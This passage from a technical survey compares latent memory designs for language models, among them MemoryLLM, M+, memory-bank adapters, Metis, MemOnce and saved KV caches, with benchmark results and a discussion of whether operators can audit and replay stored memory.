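After 20 updates, the model still answered more questions correctly than it did without the passage, but fewer than the formula predicts. The researchers suggest that a partly deleted passage may no longer contain enough information for an exact answer. They call the formula's curve a theoretical upper bound, but accuracy on SQuAD exceeded it at the second update. The curve is a prediction that assumes each lost token reduces accuracy by the same amount.

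Model editing tests whether a new statement changes the model's answers. CounterFactual, one of the two benchmarks, uses false statements so that the model can't already know them. Efficacy is the percentage of questions about the new statement that the model answers in line with it. Generalisation is the same percentage for reworded questions, and specificity is accuracy on unrelated facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three.

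| Method on CounterFactual | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM before the update | 15.7 | 17.6 | 82.1 | 22.6 |
| MemoryLLM after the update | 98.5 | 82.2 | 57.0 | 75.3 |
| IKE, which puts the statement in the prompt | 99.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 70.7 |
| ROME, which edits selected weights | 82.6 | 75.2 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.7 | 96.9 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

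On zsRE, the other benchmark, MemoryLLM scored 79.2 and the next best method 69.8. A single update therefore reliably stores a statement in the pool, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated facts in CounterFactual by 25 points. Both benchmarks test the model immediately after the update, so they don't measure how long an edit lasts.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model breaks down after very many updates. They cycled through the passages of SQuAD and NaturalQA for three days and, after each update, asked about the passage the model had just stored. Accuracy did not decline over 650,000 updates, a total rounded up to "nearly a million" in the paper's abstract. This is good evidence that the pool keeps working, but not that it retains information for long, because every question concerned the newest passage. By the formula, a passage stored 300 updates earlier has an expected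 0.01 tokens left per layer.

### M+ and the tokens that MemoryLLM threw away

MemoryLLM had trouble recalling anything from more than 20,000 text tokens back. *M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) adds a second pool to it, which stores the memory tokens that each update removes from the first. The original pool, now called short-term memory, has 10,240 memory tokens per layer. The long-term pool can grow to about 150,000 per layer, and the program permanently deletes tokens only when that pool is full, starting with the oldest. The long-term pool held 5,120 memory tokens before the tests, and filling the rest would take about 290,000 tokens of text.

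The model can't attend to the whole long-term pool at once, so M+ searches it separately in each layer for the 2,560 tokens that look most relevant to the current text. It sorts these by age and adds them to the 10,240 short-term tokens. To score relevance, one small network turns the hidden state h of the current text into a query vector, f_q(h), and another turns each stored token θ into a key vector, f_k(θ). Each vector has about a twentieth as many entries as a hidden state, and the dot product of the two is the relevance score.

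Training these networks requires examples of relevant and irrelevant tokens. The program stores the first parts of a document and takes the last part as the current text. Tokens from the same document count as relevant (θ₊), and tokens that were in the pool beforehand count as irrelevant (θ₋). The networks learn to minimise

− log p₊ − log(1 − p₋), where p₊ = ⟨f_q(h), f_k(θ₊)⟩ and p₋ = ⟨f_q(h), f_k(θ₋)⟩

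The loss is low when relevant tokens have scores near one and irrelevant tokens have scores near zero. The logarithms require scores between zero and one, but the published formula doesn't show how the model keeps them in that range. M+ also has separate small sets of adjustable weights for writing and reading, so training can improve either without disturbing the other.

In the developers' tests, M+ could still answer questions about a passage after more than 160,000 tokens of other text, an eightfold gain over MemoryLLM. Part of this gain came from using the newer Llama 3.1 as the base model and from the training done before the developers added the long-term pool. That training lasted four weeks on mostly short documents and about one more week on a mix with many longer ones. A version with these changes but no long-term pool retained information for up to 50,000 tokens on SQuAD and 30,000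 on NaturalQA, so the pool and the training that went with it account for roughly a threefold to fivefold gain.

When the long-term pool held about 81,000 tokens per layer, the search retrieved only around 30% of the tokens written from the passage that contained the answer, compared with 3% for random selection. Ranking the stored tokens by the model's ordinary attention scores instead of with the trained networks gave clearly worse recall.

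M+ also does worse than the plain model on texts that fit within the context window. On LongBench, a set of question-answering tasks, it averaged 32.8 with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, against 35.8 for Llama 3.1 reading the text directly. The largest losses came on tasks that require combining facts from several documents. Wang, Krotov and colleagues attribute this to some tokens dropping out of the short-term pool and to each chunk, when the model stores it, being able to attend only to the newest 256 memory tokens rather than to everything before it.

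The long-term pool also needs about 39 GB of storage to hold 150,000 tokens in each of 32 layers at 16 bits per value. The developers keep it in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, which adds little delay. That much storage is manageable for one long document but a lot to keep for every user of a chat service.

### Tokens the model stores but fails to use

Yan and colleagues reported much less favourable results from an outside test, in which accuracy on NaturalQA after 50 updates was 17.4% for MemoryLLM and 17.6% for M+. By then the models had taken in at most about 25,000 tokens, far below the distance over which M+ had done well in its developers' tests. Question selection may explain part of the difference, since the M+ tests used 100 questions that another language model could answer. Even so, the claim of 160,000 tokens needs independent confirmation.

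Yan and colleagues attribute much of the failure to token position. A transformer's attention depends on each token's position in the sequence. A memory token forms at one position in its own chunk, but the model later reads it at a different position in a long sequence of memories. To isolate this effect, they built a simplified pool on Llama 3.1 that stores hidden states unchanged and deletes nothing. Accuracy still dropped sharply as they added passages, and collapsed once the pool held more than 2,000 tokens. This model had not been trained to read a pool, so the problem may be less severe in MemoryLLM.

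Attention measurements in each layer, taken with 20 passages in the pool, showed that the information was still there. In layer 13, the passage with the answer received the most attention in 85.6% of cases and ranked among the top three in 95.7%. The paper's method, MemDefrag, uses this layer to pick out the relevant passages, moves them next to the question and temporarily leaves out the rest. It needs no training and reached 43.0% after 50 updates.

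An operator therefore can't treat a wrong answer as proof that information is gone from a pool. A user's address might be impossible to retrieve with an ordinary question, then become retrievable after the software starts reading the same stored vectors differently.

### Replay with random deletions

Replaying a complete text log would not reproduce a MemoryLLM pool, because each run deletes different tokens. The obstacle is narrower than it first appears. Let Eₜ be the new memory tokens that update t writes, Pₜ the whole pool afterwards, xₜ the text and rₜ the random choice of tokens to delete. Then

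Eₜ = F(Eₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Pₜ = [Delete(Pₜ₋₁, rₜ) ; Eₜ]

The random choices determine only which memory tokens remain in the pool, not their values. The only pool tokens each write uses are the newest K, which are always the complete output of the previous write. An auditor can therefore recompute every memory token the model ever wrote from the weights, the text, its division into chunks and the last K tokens of the starting pool.

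Recording those choices takes little storage. A list of the 256 deleted positions in each of 32 layers takes about 16 kB per update at two bytes per position, and the seed of the random number generator takes a few bytes in total. Without either record, the auditor knows everything the pool might contain but not what it does contain. Two copies of the model with identical logs can then answer the same question differently because only one kept the decisive tokens.

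M+ moves tokens dropped from the short-term pool into a long-term pool. Until the long-term pool is full, the two pools together contain every token written since the start, so replay can recover their combined contents without the random choices. Which pool a token is in still affects answers, because the model always has access to short-term tokens but has to search for long-term ones.

Replay also requires the starting pool, which contains web text left from training. After the first 30 updates, about 36% of MemoryLLM's pool still dates from before the user's first message. The starting state can be large. The developers' Hugging Face page for *mplus-8b*, the released version of M+, provides the contents of the long-term memory along with the weights. An operator who keeps only the weights and the chat logs no longer has the starting pool.

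### Facts in the pool and facts in the log

Random deletion makes the state unpredictable from the log, but it can't add facts about the user, because the choice of which tokens to delete is unrelated to the user. If the starting pool is also unrelated to the user, the bound from information theory still holds, so the pool contains no more information about the user than the log does, and usually less. It may contain facts about other matters that the log lacks, left over from the training text.

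Random deletion doesn't affect whether the log describes the pool's contents in words. Another reviewer asked Wang and colleagues whether they could track which memory tokens contain which pieces of information. Tracking where a token came from is feasible. The M+ team did so when they counted how many of a passage's tokens their search retrieved. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), which builds on both designs and lets users specify in plain language what the model should learn from a document, groups the stored tokens by source document. Such labels would help an operator delete a document from memory, but they don't show what a token encodes. They may also miss traces of the document in other tokens, because each write draws on the tokens from the previous write and could carry over some of the document's information.

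The example text in the M+ model card helps show what unwritten content might look like. John and David have a picnic, David mentions several times that he likes apples, and John says he can infer that David likes bananas too. The inference is in the text, so a log would include it. If John's remark were missing, the model might still form an expectation about David's tastes while processing the story, and the last 256 hidden states of each layer would go into the pool with any trace of that expectation they contained. None of the tests of MemoryLLM or M+ checked for such unwritten content. The retention tests require a short answer given in the stored passage, and the editing tests require a statement that the researchers have just supplied, so good scores show that the pool can hold information already in the log.

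## Memory banks added to existing models for use across sessions

MemoryLLM and M+ store passages of several hundred tokens, but users often reveal facts about themselves in short remarks scattered over many sessions. Jeong built six memories for that situation and compared them on Flan-T5-XL, an encoder–decoder model with three billion weights. The encoder turns the user's message into a list of vectors Z, and the decoder attends to Z while writing an answer. The program would normally then discard Z, but here it first uses Z to update a bank P, which it keeps for the next turn and the next session. The smaller bank has 64 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about half a megabyte at 32 bits per number.

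The model's own weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a set of extra matrices with 1 million to 21 million weights. The adapter lets the decoder use what is in the memory bank.

### Six adapters and three write rules

The six adapters differ in how the memory enters the model:

- The prefix adapter turns the bank into soft tokens and puts them in front of the message, before the encoder.
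- The key-value extension adds the bank's vectors to Z, so that the decoder attends to both.
- The cross-attention adapter gives the decoder a separate attention step over the bank and adds the result to its usual computation.
- The gated adapter does the same, but a learned gate controls how much of the result gets through.
- The Hebbian adapter stores a square matrix instead of a list of vectors, and the current message queries it.
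- The slot adapter keeps 64 vectors and changes only the eight that best match the current message.

These designs are more alike in implementation than the list suggests. The cross-attention and gated adapters read the bank once and pass the result to the decoder as extra positions next to Z, leaving the decoder's layers unchanged. In the paper's summary of the read rules, the prefix adapter passes its vectors to the decoder in much the same way.

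Jeong counts four write mechanisms, but the formulas contain only three, because the first four adapters all write to the bank with the same rule. None of the adapters trains its write step, because that would require passing gradients back through the whole conversation. The matrices that prepare new content for the bank therefore keep their random starting values. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so different messages should still change the bank in different ways, and the adapter learns to read the results.

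### The write rules in numbers

The rule that four of the adapters share is an attention-coupled update:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), where Q = Z·W_Q and K = Pₜ₋₁·W_K

Pₜ = γPₜ₋₁ + AᵀV, where V = Z·W_V

Each token of the message has a row in Q and a row in V, and each vector in the bank has a row in K. The matrix A contains the share of each token's content that goes to each vector in the bank. The factor γ is 0.95, so everything already in the bank shrinks by 5% at each turn.

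Take a bank of two short vectors, p₁ = (0.3, 0.6) and p₂ = (0, 0), and a message with a single token whose value is (0.5, 0.1). If 80% of the token's content goes to the first vector, the new bank is

p₁ = 0.95 × (0.3, 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.685, 0.65)

p₂ = 0.95 × (0, 0) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.02)

The first vector now blends the old content with the new, and the numbers alone don't reveal which part came from which message.

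This rule has a further weakness if the bank starts as all zeros, as the paper's explanation implies. All the vectors then get the same score and receive the same addition, so they stay identical at every turn. A bank of 64 vectors would hold 64 copies of the same vector unless the code breaks the tie, for example by starting from random vectors.

The Hebbian rule takes its name from Donald Hebb's theory that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Each of the n tokens in a message supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both computed from Z, and the update adds their outer products to a matrix:

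Mₜ = γMₜ₋₁ + (1/n) Σᵢ kᵢᵀvᵢ

If the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds one, the program scales the matrix back to a norm of one. Reading multiplies a query by the matrix. Suppose the first message stores the value (0.3, 0.6) under the key (1, 0), and the second stores (0.5, 0.1) under the key (0, 1). The matrix then has the rows

0.95 × (0.3, 0.6) = (0.285, 0.57)

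(0.5, 0.1)

The query (1, 0) returns the first row, which is the first value at 95% strength and none of the second. If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), closer to the first, the same query would return (0.585, 0.63), a mixture of both values. Hebbian memory therefore works well when keys point in clearly different directions. The smaller version has keys of 256 numbers, so at most 256 keys can be fully independent.

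### Forgetting curves on LoCoMo

Jeong tested the adapters on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations spanning many sessions. LoCoMo labels the turns that contain the evidence for each answer, so a question's lag can be measured as the number of turns from the oldest evidence to the end of the conversation. The model received only the current turn and its memory bank, not the earlier text.

The score compares two answers from the same adapter, one with its bank intact and one with the bank set to zero. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, and the memory recall rate is the share of the possible improvement that the bank achieves:

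recall rate = max(0, F1 with memory − F1 with empty memory) / (1 − F1 with empty memory)

The original model has no memory bank to empty, so its recall rate is zero by construction. Its F1 was still 6.4%, because it sometimes guesses part of an answer correctly. The table lists the recall rates beside the absolute F1 scores, which are the sum of that 6.4% and each adapter's reported net benefit. The large memories have ten times the capacity of the small ones.

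| Adapter | Recall rate, small (%) | F1, small (%) | Recall rate, large (%) | F1, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Prefix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Key-value extension | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 12.7 |
| Gated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Cross-attention | 11.9 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| Slots | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Hebbian | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

With the small memory, three adapters collapsed. The other three had recall of 9.5% to 17.9% when the evidence was fewer than 32 turns old, and 7.1% to 9.2% when it was at least 256 turns old. With the large memory, all six had positive recall at every lag. According to the paper's text, the Hebbian adapter had the best average with the large memory, but in its table the key-value extension is ahead. That average gives the 28 questions with the shortest lag as much weight as the 395 with the longest.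 If every question is weighted equally, the Hebbian adapter comes first, with 10.6% against 10.2% for the key-value extension.

Absolute scores were low, with even the best adapter reaching an F1 of only 13.2%, about twice that of a model with no memory. The three collapsed adapters also made the model's answers worse. The prefix adapter and the key-value extension each scored 4.1% with an empty bank and almost nothing with a full one, so the stored vectors were ruining answers that the model could otherwise get partly right. The recall rate does not show this because it counts every negative result as zero. For the same reason, it tends to overstate how well the working adapters perform. If a bank changed answers at random, the improvements would raise the rate without being offset by the losses.

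Jeong attributes the collapse to lack of capacity and to less selective writing. Less selective writing can't be the whole explanation, because the cross-attention adapter had the best score with the same write rule and bank size as the three that failed. It also did slightly worse with the large bank. If the vectors in a bank are copies of one another, enlarging the bank spreads the same content more thinly instead of storing more, so the large bank may have helped the other three by weakening a signal that had been overwhelming the decoder.

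The recall of old evidence is also hard to reconcile with the decay rate. After 256 turns at 0.95 per turn, about two millionths of the original content remains. If two conversations have the same last 256 turns, their Hebbian matrices can differ by at most about four millionths, whatever the users said before, because scaling two matrices back to a norm of one never moves them further apart. Yet the large Hebbian adapter had a recall rate of 10.3% for evidence at least that old. Some of those facts may have come up again later, and some questions also have newer evidence. The bank may also help more generally, for instance by steering the model towards the short answers that LoCoMo expects. Loading the bank from a different conversation would separate these explanations, but the paper compares each bank only with an empty one.

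A second test ran the small memories through 30 sessions. After each session, the models were tested on every question answerable from the sessions so far. At the end, cross-attention had an F1 of 11.0%, Hebbian 10.6% and slots 9.7%. The model without memory rose from zero to 5.6%. It could not carry information between sessions, so part of every adapter's rise probably comes from the changing set of questions.

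Jeong presents the work as a pilot study, with one model, one dataset and little computing power, and expects much better results from training the whole model with a far larger bank. All the experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between adapters may be due to chance.

### Metis and the memory matrix in every layer

*Metis* (2026) builds the memory into the model's own layers and trains it on a much larger scale, producing what its developers call a memory foundation model. According to State of AI's *Metis*, a newsletter article about the paper, the design adds a matrix to every layer of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. The matrix starts at zero and changes after each step of a conversation. The layer scores the hidden states of the new tokens, selects the most important ones and writes them to the matrix with a gated form of the delta rule, the same kind of correcting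 update used in the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer. To read, the layer queries the matrix with its current hidden state and blends the result with ordinary attention.

The original weights stay frozen here too, but the new parts are trained to write to the memory as well as read from it. Their training data included nearly a million synthetic examples, many with instructions to remember, update or forget something. The memory lasts as long as the program keeps the matrices, though each update gives older content less weight and new facts interfere with similar old ones.

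In the main tests, the model read a history once and then answered questions without access to the text. State of AI reports that the largest version, with 27 billion weights, scored 26.7 on the "Gold" version of LoCoMo, compared with about 0.1 for the same model without a memory. Performance fell when a single update exceeded a few hundred words. Irrelevant content in the memory also harmed other abilities, and the four-billion-weight version lost 22 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

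In *RPMem*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) test the released nine-billion-weight version of Metis against their own parametric memory, which merges each session into a fixed-size state and decodes that state into small changes to the model's weights. On PERMA, a benchmark in which a user's preferences form and change over ordered sessions, Metis scored 80.2% and RPMem 85.5%, while an eight-billion-weight model with the full text in its context scored 72.5%. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model still respects a preference after unrelated conversation, Metis scored 39.1% after 70 turns, slightly below the 39.8% that the eight-billion-weight model scored without seeing the history.

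### Banks that grow and banks that stay fixed

A fixed-size matrix has to blend facts together as they accumulate. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the store grow. When added to an existing model, it divides the history into chunks of up to 512 tokens and keeps the final-layer hidden states of the last eighth of each chunk, which is 64 vectors for a full chunk. The 16 most recent chunks are always available. Older ones move to ordinary memory or disk, and when a new message arrives, the program searches them for the 64 that look most relevant. Small trained networks then turn the selected vectors into keys and values for each attention layer. MemOnce searches only once per message, whereas M+ repeats its search in every layer.

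The 1,313-fold reduction in cache that the abstract claims at one million tokens is based only on the 25 MB in use on the GPU. Each full chunk takes up 320 KB, so the whole bank for a million tokens is about 640 MB, roughly a fiftieth of the ordinary cache.

On five benchmarks with histories of 4,000 to one million tokens, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with MemOnce averaged 60.1%, compared with 54.3% for the same model reading the full text. The advantage was largest on the longest histories, where MemOnce raised accuracy from 33.6% to 48.0%. On LoCoMo, whose histories average about 21,000 tokens, the model did slightly better reading the full text, scoring 69.6% against 67.0% with MemOnce. Nie and colleagues suggest that MemOnce's search helps by keeping irrelevant text out of the model's attention.

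Metis did badly in the same comparison. Its four-billion-parameter version scored 9.4% on LoCoMo, and 25.1% after the researchers retrained it. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 23.5% with 32,000 tokens of history in memory, compared with 92.0% for the original model. A competing system's developers reported these figures, but they are consistent with the interference that the newsletter describes.

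*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds its memory bank before the agent starts work and never changes it. A frozen model separately processes each chunk of text, such as part of an old conversation or a card describing how to carry out a task. For each chunk, the bank stores the text, the last hidden state as a search key, and a longer run of final hidden states as the content. When a query arrives, the model retrieves the chunks whose keys best match its own hidden state. A small network then selects how many vectors from each chunk to put in the input, possibly none. Reinforcement learning trains these choices by rewarding correct answers and actions.

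With two Qwen2.5 models, ElasticMem answered about a quarter more questions correctly than the strongest competing method. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, success rates rose by 66.3% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger. These are relative gains. Some of the competing methods did poorly; with the smaller model, the text-based MemoryBank answered 37% of the questions correctly and completed 8% of the household tasks.

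### A latent queue that helps to find text

*EvoEmbedding* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses latent vectors to help a search engine find the right passage of text, so the vectors don't need to contain the answer. Such engines usually turn each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, without regard to what came before. If a user schedules a meeting and later postpones it, a search for the meeting time may return the old message. EvoEmbedding reads the conversation in order and keeps a queue of 512 latent tokens. Each new segment adds a few tokens, which push out the oldest ones, and the model computes the segment's embedding from both its text and the queue. The query's embedding also depends on the queue, so the same question can lead to different passages at different points in a conversation.

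A token leaves the queue after a fixed number of steps, but some of its information can last longer because the model reads the old queue whenever it writes new tokens. The embeddings of earlier segments also stay in the search index after the tokens that influenced them have left the queue.

A simple retrieval system using EvoEmbedding answered 77.6% of questions on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, while LightMem, a dedicated text-memory system, answered 70.2%. *MemOnce* tested EvoEmbedding on the same benchmark as a latent memory, without the retrieved text, and it scored 16.4%. The two EvoEmbedding tests may have used different judges and answering models, but the gap suggests that its queue is much better at locating a fact than at storing it.

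### Session histories read in one go

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are records of many sessions, but in the MemOnce and EvoEmbedding experiments the system processes the whole history as one long input and then answers questions about it. The scores therefore show how much the system retains from a long context, not how well a saved state works in a new session.

Jeong's test comes closer, since the model loses its working context after every turn and only the bank carries information from one session to the next. The PERMA results provide similar evidence for Metis and RPMem. ElasticMem separates writing from reading completely by encoding every chunk before any query arrives. But nothing the agent does in one episode is added to the bank for the next, so the experiments don't show an agent learning from its own past sessions.

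### Replaying a bank that keeps accumulating

In Jeong's design, the adapter stops changing when training ends, but every new turn still updates the bank without any gradients, which Jeong calls conversational learning. Two users of the same model end up with different banks, and a copy of the released weights contains neither. The write rules involve no random choices while the model is in use, but replaying a user's complete log also requires the random matrices from before training. An operator who discards these matrices because they are untrained would make replay impossible.

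Replaying the last 200 turns of the log from an empty matrix reproduces the Hebbian adapter's matrix to within about 0.00004, because the limit on how far two matrices can differ applies here too. Unlike that matrix, RPMem's state has no fixed decay. A trained gate controls how much old content to keep, so old sessions may affect the state indefinitely.

ElasticMem is the easiest of these systems to audit because it stores each chunk's text next to its vectors, and anyone with the frozen encoder can recompute the vectors from the text. In EvoEmbedding, the answering model receives passages of text, not the latent queue. A log of its prompts therefore gives a readable record of what the memory contributed, but not of why the search selected those passages.

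With Metis, the transcript can contain facts that the memory matrix no longer holds. If a user mentions that Alice likes burgers and later asks the model to forget it, both messages stay in the transcript, and a reader can't tell from them whether the matrix still holds the fact. The model's next reply can also be misleading. State of AI describes cases in which the forget instruction had removed a fact from the memory, but the model still repeated it in its next reply.

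Whether these banks hold anything not stated in the log is still largely untested. LoCoMo marks the turns that contain the evidence for its questions, which makes it possible to measure lag but mostly limits the test to things somebody said. PERMA tests preferences that change over time, and a model could do well by storing a conclusion about the user that isn't stated in any message. But as in the BABILong example of the milk, accuracy doesn't show whether the model stored the conclusion or drew it only when asked.

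## Saving and retrieving key-value caches

The memory banks in the last section condense a conversation into relatively few vectors. An operator can instead save the model's KV cache, which has separate keys and values for every token. Han and colleagues count a KV cache as long-term memory only if the system stores it and reuses it in later sessions. A program can reload a saved cache whole or search it for entries relevant to the current text. It can also train a much smaller cache to stand in for a long document.

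### What a saved cache contains

Each of a layer's parallel attention operations, or heads, produces a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for token i. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, write the cache of one head after t tokens as

Cₜ = (Kₜ, Vₜ), where Kₜ = [k₁; …; kₜ] and Vₜ = [v₁; …; vₜ]

The complete cache has such a pair of lists for every key-value head in every layer. It doesn't include queries, because the model uses a token's query only while processing that token. The number of bytes per token is

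2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama-2-7B, the base model of MemoryLLM, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every key or value has 128 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the keys and values for one token take 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. Those for ten thousand tokens take about 5 GB, more than a third of the space needed for the model's weights.

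Newer models store less per token. In Qwen3-8B, groups of query heads share their keys and values, so each of its 36 layers stores eight key-value pairs per token instead of 32. *PACE* (2026), a paper on long agent sessions, puts this cache at 144 KiB per token. DeepSeek-V3.2 stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, and its cache takes 70.3 KB per token according to *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026). Most layers of Gemma 4 12B attend only to about the last thousand tokens, and *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (Schelpe, 2026) measured its cache at 36.4 KiB per token.

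The table applies these figures to a year of one user's conversations, at an assumed 30,000 tokens a day. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a proposal for saving a personal assistant's sessions, uses the same assumption.

| Stored form | 10,000 tokens | One user for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of Llama-2-7B | 5.2 GB | 5.7 TB |
| Cache of Qwen3-8B | 1.5 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7 GB | 0.8 TB |
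| Cache of Gemma 4 12B | 0.4 GB | 0.4 TB |
| Plain text | 45 KB | 49 MB |

A program can shrink a cache by deleting entries. Kim and Park's method follows attention from token to token to estimate which entries will be needed for later text. With half the entries deleted, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.5 on LongBench, compared with 45.4 with the full cache. With 90% deleted, it averaged 36.9. Kfir and Kfir reject deletion for long-term memory because it discards evidence that may be necessary to answer a later question.

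### Reloading a whole session

In the simplest use of a saved cache, the model reads a session once and the program writes the cache to disk. When the user returns, the program loads the cache and appends the new message. If the session occupied positions 0 to N − 1, the new message starts at position N.

Kfir and Kfir list the conditions under which reusing a saved cache is mathematically identical to reading the old text again. The tokens must be the same from the first one onward, including any fixed instructions. The weights, attention mask and position settings must also match, and the cache must be uncompressed. Rounding can still differ between runs, so they propose checking equality within a tolerance.

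The requirement that the weights match causes the most trouble in practice. Qwen3-8B can't load a cache from Llama-2-7B because the two models have different numbers of layers and heads. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B could load it without an error, but would compare new queries with keys from the old weights. After a model update, an operator has to recompute every saved cache from the text or accept a mismatch of unknown size.

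For this reason KV-LTM keeps the text of every session as the permanent record and uses the cache only to save time. The design was motivated partly by a comparison on 97 questions from LongMemEval, in which GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly with the whole history in its context and ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly with its own memory feature. However, KV-LTM would not reproduce the full-history condition, because it reads each saved session separately and then combines the answers, so the model never attends to two sessions at once. Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured the design's accuracy.

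Schelpe has measured a related system, a commercial package from his company, Corbenic AI. The software stored 50 million tokens of chat logs, code, papers and web text as 3,125 blocks of 16,000 tokens. The text contained 100 planted records, each with a four-digit code, and decoys with other codes. Schelpe asked the questions only after the software had stored all the text. The software loaded all 100 requested blocks without recomputing them. Gemma 4 12B gave the right code 82 times, and the 31-billion-weight version 98 times. Loading a block took the smaller model 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds to recompute it. For the larger model, the times were 0.35 and 1.48 seconds.

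The paper calls this a 50-million-token window, but the model had only one 16,000-token block available at a time, and the experiment left out the search for the right block by meaning. The company also produced the results itself, and the paper relies on earlier work by Schelpe for the claim that a restored cache gives exactly the same outputs as a fresh one. The test does support the claim that a fast local disk can return old caches sooner than a GPU can rebuild them, though storing them took 1.86 TB for the smaller model and 6.25 TB for the larger.

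### Matched by text or held under a session name

A server can look up a saved cache by its text or by a session name. With lookup by text, the client sends the whole conversation every time. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, describe how LMCache, a widely used caching system, does this lookup. It divides the input into chunks and looks for stored keys and values from the first chunk onwards. It stops at the first chunk that doesn't match, and the model computes the rest.

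A cache retrieved by prefix matching always agrees with the current transcript. If the user deletes a sentence from the second turn, the match ends there, and the model recomputes everything that follows. Losing the cache slows the model down but doesn't change its answer, apart from rounding differences.

With a session name, or handle, the server keeps the state and the client sends only the new text. *PACE* uses persistent sessions of this kind and transmits only new tokens at each step. Nothing compares the stored state with the transcript unless the software makes a separate check. If an application deletes a message from its own copy of the conversation but not from the server's cache, the message can still influence the answers. In *PACE*, the model also attends to only about 2,000 selected tokens at each step, and the transcript alone doesn't show which ones. An operator could detect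 edits by storing a fingerprint of the tokens with each cache and comparing it with the current transcript before every use.

Ikeda and colleagues tested a looser form of text matching, which reuses the cache of a document even when different text comes before it. This runs into the problem of position. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

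(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A key stored after rotation still encodes its old position. KV-Repurpose saves keys before rotation and applies the rotation for their new positions when it reuses them.

When a model reads two documents in one prompt, the hidden states of the second can draw on the first. Separately cached documents lack these links, even after their positions are corrected. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 0.42 with both cached and fresh documents on QASPER, whose questions each concern a single research paper. On three sets of questions that require several documents, its scores fell with cached documents from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.40.

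This kind of reuse finds far more matches. In a simulated service with 30 GB of cache, where four in five requests began with their own timestamp, it supplied 63.9% of tokens from the cache, compared with 3.3% for matching from the first token. But a document's stored vectors may differ from those the model would compute in the new request, because they may have been affected by text that preceded the document when the model first read it. Ikeda and colleagues therefore compute each document's cache in a separate request that contains no user content.

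### Finding stored keys with a query

Reloading a long cache means that the model has to attend to all of it. Retrieval limits attention to the stored entries that best match the current token. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, added this to a 12-layer transformer that read documents in segments of 512 tokens. One layer, usually the ninth, had an external memory, and after each segment the program appended that layer's keys and values to it. For every new token, each head in that layer did the following:

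1. It searched the memory for the 32 keys with the highest dot products with its query. The search was approximate and found about 90% of the true best matches.
2. It applied a softmax to those scores and added up the corresponding values to get V_m.
3. It attended to the recent text in the usual way to get V_c.
4. It combined the two as gV_m + (1 − g)V_c, where g is a number between zero and one that each head learned in training.

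Most heads learned to rely almost entirely on the memory. On long web pages, a memory of 8,192 tokens lowered perplexity from 17.20 to 14.42. Larger memories helped further, and on mathematics papers the gains continued up to 262,000 tokens. In tests with larger models, a Memorizing Transformer with about 8,000 tokens of memory predicted text as well as an ordinary model with five times as many weights. The researchers also examined ten cases in which the model had to predict a lemma's name in a computer-checked proof, and in eight it had retrieved the lemma's definition. Storage is modest because only one layer has a memory. With eight heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits, the keys and values for each token take 4 KB, so 262,000 tokens take about 1 GB.

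*Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) explains why such a lookup can work: it approximates full attention by ignoring the entries with small weights. Let ρ be the share of full attention that the retrieved entries would receive, u′ the output computed from them alone, and r the weighted average of all the other values. The full output u is then ρu′ + (1 − ρ)r, so the error is

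u − u′ = (1 − ρ)(r − u′)

Retrieving only a few cache entries causes little error when those entries receive nearly all the attention. *KVMem* (2026) measured how concentrated attention was in a software-repair agent whose history averaged 103 blocks of 128 tokens. The eight blocks with the most attention received 66.5% of it, and the top 16 received 77.0%. Retrieving only the top eight would therefore omit about a third of the attention, though the agent may not need all of it to act correctly.

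### Stale keys and LongMem

In Memorizing Transformers, the saved keys became stale during training because the model's weights kept changing after the keys were computed. Wu and colleagues reduced this effect by rescaling all keys and queries to comparable sizes. Training with a very large memory was still sometimes unstable, so for the largest sizes they first trained with a smaller memory and then fine-tuned with the larger one.

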